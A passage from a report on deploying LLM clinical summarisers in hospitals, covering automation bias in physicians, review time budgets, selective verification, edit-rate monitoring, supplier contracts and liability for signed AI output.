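**Showing counter-evidence.** The screen can show information that conflicts with the output, such as the note recording that apixaban was restarted. This should work better than relying on clinicians to learn from results over time, as some intensive care staff hope to do. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision.

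The 105 physicians in the first experiment gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise it. The task was artificial because they had no other information about the patients, but clinicians get even less feedback in practice, and a family doctor rarely learns which summaries were wrong.

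Counter-evidence therefore has to appear beside the output it contradicts. This is easy when two notes disagree but harder when the evidence is a matter of judgement, because a language model instructed to argue against an output can nearly always produce an objection, and some clinicians will then reject correct outputs. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke suggest a less directive prompt, a short checklist where physicians record which other factors or opinions they considered. This remains a proposal, and a busy clinician could tick the boxes without thinking.

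A randomised trial directly supports warning clinicians of uncertainty. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The software calculated this rating from the judgements of three other language models. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

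The physicians received the general figure and the case ratings together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. False alarms are a bigger concern. Suppose a warning light flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. When half the outputs are wrong, as in this trial, about 89% of its warnings are justified. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, the same light gives 135 warnings in 1,000 cases, of which only 40 (30%) are justified. Clinicians who investigate the other 95 lose time, and after a few weeks they may start to ignore the light.

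A wrong green light could also do harm in the same way as a citation that appears to support the advice. Other models may be good at spotting an error that a researcher has inserted into sound advice, but they may share the module's mistakes if they were trained on similar data. The hospital should therefore include some of the module's natural errors in its test and count how many get a green light.

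**Changing the form of the explanation.** *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment with 101 radiologists and 2,020 assessments. Step-by-step explanations improved accuracy the most, while lists of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow incorrect advice. Replacing a list with a step-by-step explanation takes very little effort to try, though the explanation usually takes longer to read.

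Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that clinicians might resist wrong advice better if they felt accountable for their decisions and understood how the system produces its advice. The mammography study didn't test either idea. Accountability could backfire, because a doctor who fears blame for overruling the AI may find it safer to agree.

A hospital can test any of these remedies as a third version of the module, alongside the versions with and without links. The time a remedy takes deserves as much attention as the errors it helps catch. A compulsory question that takes 20 seconds to answer adds about five and a half hours of clinicians' time for every 1,000 summaries. If the question appears only when a summary changes a medicine or omits a listed allergy, clinicians won't have to answer it for most summaries.

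## Keeping review effective in daily use

Hospitals buy summarisers mainly to save time, but reviewing the summaries uses some of the time saved. A summariser saves no time if checking a summary takes as long as writing one, and a doctor who signs after a few seconds has probably not reviewed the summary.

### The time budget

Suppose a doctor takes 12 minutes to write a discharge summary from scratch, and the module drafts one with 480 words and 40 statements. The doctor reads 240 words a minute, roughly the speed that *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* uses for its reading times, and needs 15 seconds to compare each statement with its source.

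| What the doctor does | Reading | Checking | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at the summary and signs | 10 seconds | None | Almost 12 minutes |
| Reads it without opening any sources | 2 minutes | None | 10 minutes |
| Reads it and checks 8 statements | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Reads it and checks all 40 statements | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | None |

The hospital can use the first row as a rough check on whether doctors are reading the summaries. A doctor who signs after ten seconds has read about 40 of the 480 words, so if most sign-offs are that fast, the summaries are going out unreviewed.

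The 15-second figure applies when the clinician has a link to the right passage. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI models that judge other models' output, cites a study in which physicians took around ten minutes to rate one summary on nine qualities.

The best evidence that an AI tool can still save time when users review its output comes from a randomised trial of Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system that searches and summarises a patient's record and links every claim to its source. Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) ran the trial with 20 participants and 200 cases. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants finished tasks 37.6% faster with Scout than with the record alone, and that their answers were no less accurate. But the researchers found no fabricated content in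 the 187 Scout claims they checked by hand, so participants had few invented statements to catch, and the trial provides little evidence of whether they would have caught them.

Other trials may leave the same gap. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, a randomised trial registration, lists workload, time and satisfaction among its outcomes, but not errors caught.

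### A pilot in which physicians checked everything

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that good drafts and a convenient screen did not save time. The software drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases followed their treatment, and placed each section beside a chart of the data. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and rated them on 12 scales from 1 to 10, where 5 represented their usual practice of writing reports by hand.

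The drafts scored 4.86 on average, close to the physicians' own standard. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and raised one minor safety concern. Yet they rated the time saved at 4.79, which is statistically indistinguishable from no saving. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox" because physicians are professionally responsible for the whole report and so have to verify all of it, however accurate the draft is.

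That explanation is plausible, but the pilot didn't test it. Nobody timed the reviews, and the physicians' ratings of the time saved ranged from 4.00 to 5.38. Fourteen of the 24 cases were urgent, which is where a full check makes the most sense. The pilot also had no comparison group with less responsibility, and no planted errors to show whether full verification caught more than a partial check would have. It supports the claim that accurate drafts don't automatically save time more strongly than the claim that responsibility is the reason.

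### Choosing which statements to check

Zhang, Yu and colleagues recommend selective verification, in which the clinician checks only part of the output. This can be a fixed set of items, such as medicines, allergies and pending results. Software can instead flag the statements that seem doubtful, but it will miss some errors.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) shows how many errors can remain when only some predictions are reviewed. Its software made predictions from clinical notes, accepted 72.3% of them and sent the rest for review. If it had accepted every prediction, about 1,425 would have been wrong. Reviewers would see about 861 of these errors while checking only 28% of the cases, but the other 564, about 40%, would reach users unreviewed.

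*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) examined a selector's mistakes more closely. One model answered 160 questions about heart disease, and a second compared each claim with passages from the guidelines. A single run of this check caught only 36% to 41% of the 59 errors that the researchers confirmed. Three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. These figures are probably too high, because the 59 include only errors that at least one run flagged.

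False alarms were also common, as only about half of the flagged claims were real errors. The software also rewrote the claims it flagged, and these rewrites introduced 17 of the 49 real errors left in the final answers. Hospitals should therefore prefer software that flags doubtful statements to software that silently rewrites them.

A specialist then reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the software's verdicts. Another model had disputed 11 of these, and three of the 11 were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. Disagreement between models is therefore useful for choosing what a person should check. But disputed claims made up less than 4% of all accepted claims. If the same error rates held across all 14,274 accepted claims, about 140 errors would be among the disputed claims and 310 among the rest, so a reviewer who looked only at disputed claims would miss about two-thirds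 of the errors. This estimate is rough because the specialist's sample contained only five errors.

A model's uncertainty about its own text has similar limits. *VERGE* (2026), which describes a system for finding symptoms of colorectal cancer in notes, found that this uncertainty reflected ambiguity in the source. It was useful for choosing which claims to check again, but too imprecise for automatic corrections.

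None of these selectors solves omissions, and AI judges mostly miss them too. People may do relatively better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. The clinician's fixed list should therefore include checking the allergy list itself, whatever the software flags. The hospital also needs someone to check a random sample of unflagged statements, because otherwise it won't know how many errors the selector misses.

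### What to record

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt and software version | Did the errors begin with an update? |
| Documents and values used, with their dates | Did the module lack the information or misread it? |
| Original draft and signed version | What did the clinician change? |
| Links opened and time on screen | Could the clinician have checked the output? |
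| Overrides of a score, with reasons | Which important facts does the score leave out? |
| Later outcomes, and the care given | Did an error reach the patient? Do predicted risks match events? |

Some of this information may be hard to get. None of the three commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues audited provided a version identifier, so they could record only the date of each note. A hospital in that position can't tell whether two errors a month apart came from the same version of the software.

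At Duke, users can save a prompt for reuse, and the system logs each run of it with the response, citations and any feedback. If a fault emerges once a prompt is in clinical use, staff can use these logs to look up who used it. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary prompt before its clinical use found that the model sometimes misread written dose instructions and added the doses up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. The team changed the prompt so that the model copies medication information word for word and never calculates a dose, then applied the rule to all of Scout.

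Records of human decisions can also expose a poor model. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

Click logs are weaker evidence of review. A doctor can open a link without reading the passage, or check the drug chart in another window, which the log won't record. If managers judge individual doctors by how many links they open, doctors will open more links without necessarily reading them.

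### What a low edit rate can mean

Many products report how much of a draft clinicians change. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) untouched. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

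In a separate set of 356 notes that the physicians rated, 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. If such errors were equally common in the untouched notes, about eight of the 143 would have contained one. The other 135 or so may have needed no changes, in which case the edit record would be the same whether a physician read them carefully or not at all.

A high edit rate is just as hard to interpret. The ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot found no errors in the 26 notes they rated, yet typically changed about a third of the words in their notes. They may have been editing for style. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described shortening drafts, removing repetition and replacing everyday words with medical terms.

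Counting changed words also gives too little weight to important corrections. Changing "stopped" to "resumed" in a 200-word summary changes only 0.5% of the words but could prevent a stroke. Rewriting a paragraph about the patient's diet would count for far more.

Periodic blind re-review can separate good output from inattentive review. A clinician receives a random sample of original drafts with the patients' records, but doesn't learn what the signing doctor changed. After this clinician has listed the errors, staff look for each one in the signed version. Two wards with identical edit rates could get very different results:

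| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries re-reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Left unedited by the signing doctor | 170 | 170 |
| Serious errors in the drafts | 8 | 40 |
| Corrected before signing | 6 | 6 |
| Still in the signed summaries | 2 | 34 |

Doctors on ward A corrected 75% of the errors and those on ward B corrected 15%, although both groups made the same number of corrections. Ward B needs a better module and a better review process. The figure for ward A is uncertain because it is based on only eight errors, so the hospital should combine results from several rounds before praising ward A's doctors.

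The re-reviewers will miss errors too, and the hospital can estimate how many by mixing in a few drafts with known errors. It also has to keep the instructions the same in every round so that the error rates are comparable. At ten minutes a summary, re-reviewing 200 takes about 33 hours, which a hospital might manage every three months for a widely used module.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking over time what share of notes clinicians edit heavily and what share they leave unedited. This takes almost no effort and can show when a re-review should happen sooner than planned. If the share of unedited notes rises from 15% to 40% without a software update, declining attention is a more likely reason than better drafts.

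### Dividing the work between clinician, hospital and supplier

The clinician is best placed to check the statements on the fixed list, correct individual outputs and report faults. The hospital should monitor calibration and summary errors, run the re-reviews and decide whether the module stays in use. The supplier has to find and fix the causes of faults and tell every affected hospital.

In the United States, the federal duty on developers to keep monitoring the predictive tools in certified record software ends this month. A hospital that wants its supplier to share this work will need a contract that requires it. In England, the safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 already require monitoring and incident management after a system goes into use, but *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) notes that they don't define how to monitor an AI model whose behaviour changes.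 Gigiu proposes tracking feature attributions over time, though this hasn't been tested in practice. If creatinine suddenly contributed twice as much to readmission scores, for instance, staff could check whether the laboratory had changed its units.

Stanford's hospitals monitor summaries largely with software. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a tool for asking questions about a patient's record. The team ran an automated check on a 10% sample of sessions from the first three months and estimates that a summary contains on average 0.73 statements with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradict it. For fixed tasks, the team also keeps a set of test patients with clinician-approved answers. It periodically extracts some of these patients' data again, which can reveal that a change elsewhere in the record system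 has cut off part of the input.

An AI judge that checks summaries needs monitoring too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends audit logs, version tracking and periodic re-validation for AI judges in clinical use. Without these, an update to the judge could lower the reported error rate while the summaries stay the same. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring tools by capability, such as summarisation, instead of monitoring each one separately. A fault in the discharge summariser would then prompt a check of the tool that writes nurses' handover summaries, which may use the same model.

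How much central checking a module gets can depend on how many people use it. At Duke, someone who saves a prompt for personal use must check every output. To be shared with up to about five people, the prompt must score above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patients. Sharing it with 6 to 20 people requires at least 30 evaluated runs, and a prompt approved for the whole health system gets continuing automated checks. By August 2026, users had saved 752 prompts, two of which had full approval.

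This is a practical way to handle hundreds of prompts, but the early stages provide little assurance. A prompt that fails for one patient in five would get through five patients without a failure about a third of the time. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

### Contracts, updates and withdrawal

The hospital may have no direct control over the model. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch hospital evaluated Epic's tool for drafting hospital summaries. Epic chose and maintained the underlying model, and the research team could not configure or replace it. A hospital in this position can ask for these contract terms:

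- The supplier identifies the version behind every output and gives notice, say 30 days, before changing the model, the prompt or the data that the module reads.
- The hospital can test the new version on its own records first, and delay it or return to the old one if it fails.
- The supplier provides the 31 source attributes for each predictive tool, and provides them again with every update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends.
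- Any error rate comes with the definition of an error, the instructions to reviewers and the number of outputs they examined.
- The hospital can export the logs, including inputs and original drafts.
- The supplier reports serious faults found at other hospitals and has a deadline for fixing them.
- The hospital can switch the module off without a financial penalty.

A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get all of these. Version identifiers, notice of changes and the right to switch the tool off should come first, because the hospital can do much of the remaining work itself.

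After an update, staff should repeat the parts of the assessment that it could affect. If the model or prompt changes, they should rerun the saved test records, including near misses such as "held" changed to "stopped". A new screen design requires another timed test with clinicians. A retrained risk score needs a new calibration check, and so does an existing score after the hospital starts a programme that prevents readmissions.

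Changes to the records a model receives are easy to overlook. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out Scout's option to search a patient's whole history and replaced it with a two-year window. Full-history searches had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for 30-day searches. Users can still search further back by entering dates, but a doctor who accepts the two-year window could miss a penicillin reaction that appears only in an older note. Tests of the model's accuracy may not detect this omission.

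Developers can also turn each fault they find into a permanent test. In May 2026 the Duke team found that part of Scout could fail midway through a task, which might have let Scout write an answer with no supporting evidence. The team moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every release.

The hospital should decide in advance which findings would lead it to narrow or withdraw a module, when nobody yet has a failing product to defend. It could set rules like these:

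| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The summariser often gets the status of medicines wrong | Remove medicines from the generated text and show the list from the record |
| Errors are common only in very long records | Switch the summariser off for those patients |
| Risks near the threshold are wrong by more than 5 percentage points | Hide the percentage until someone has recalibrated it |
| Signed summaries contain more serious errors than handwritten ones did | Withdraw the summariser |
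| Adequate review takes as long as writing | Withdraw the summariser, unless it improves quality |

The fourth rule requires a baseline, so before the hospital introduces the module, it should re-review a sample of summaries that doctors wrote without it. Doctors also forget allergies, and withdrawing a module that makes fewer errors than they do would harm patients.

### Liability for an output that nobody could check

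The law on who pays when a clinician signs a faulty AI output is still developing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues state that physicians retain full liability when they use AI tools and that malpractice insurance often excludes incidents involving AI. Their sources are two articles from 2024, so a hospital should ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether it currently covers such incidents.

"Full liability" also needs some qualification, because a negligence claim usually depends on whether the clinician took reasonable care. A doctor who could have opened the restart note with one click but didn't is in a weaker position than one whose screen gave no sign that the note existed. The patient may also have a claim against the hospital for choosing or monitoring the module carelessly, or against the manufacturer for a defective product. The rules differ between countries, and a contract between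 hospital and supplier can settle which of them pays without removing the patient's rights.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, strengthens claims against manufacturers. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause harm, the mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. A supplier therefore couldn't avoid paying the patient just because a doctor had signed the summary, though the patient would still have to establish a defect.

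In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor who is required to sign a summary, but has only 30 seconds to approve its 40 statements, can end up in this position. The signature puts the doctor's name on the summary, but the patient is no safer than if the software had sent it directly.

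Requiring a signature may still make doctors read more carefully, and it lets the patient and the family doctor know whom to call. These benefits depend on the doctor having enough time and information to find an error, which the hospital can check in its own logs. If doctors have only four minutes to review, the hospital could ask them to sign for just the medicines, allergies and pending results they have checked, and label the rest as unverified generated text. Courts may not accept that division of responsibility, but the next reader would know which lines to check.
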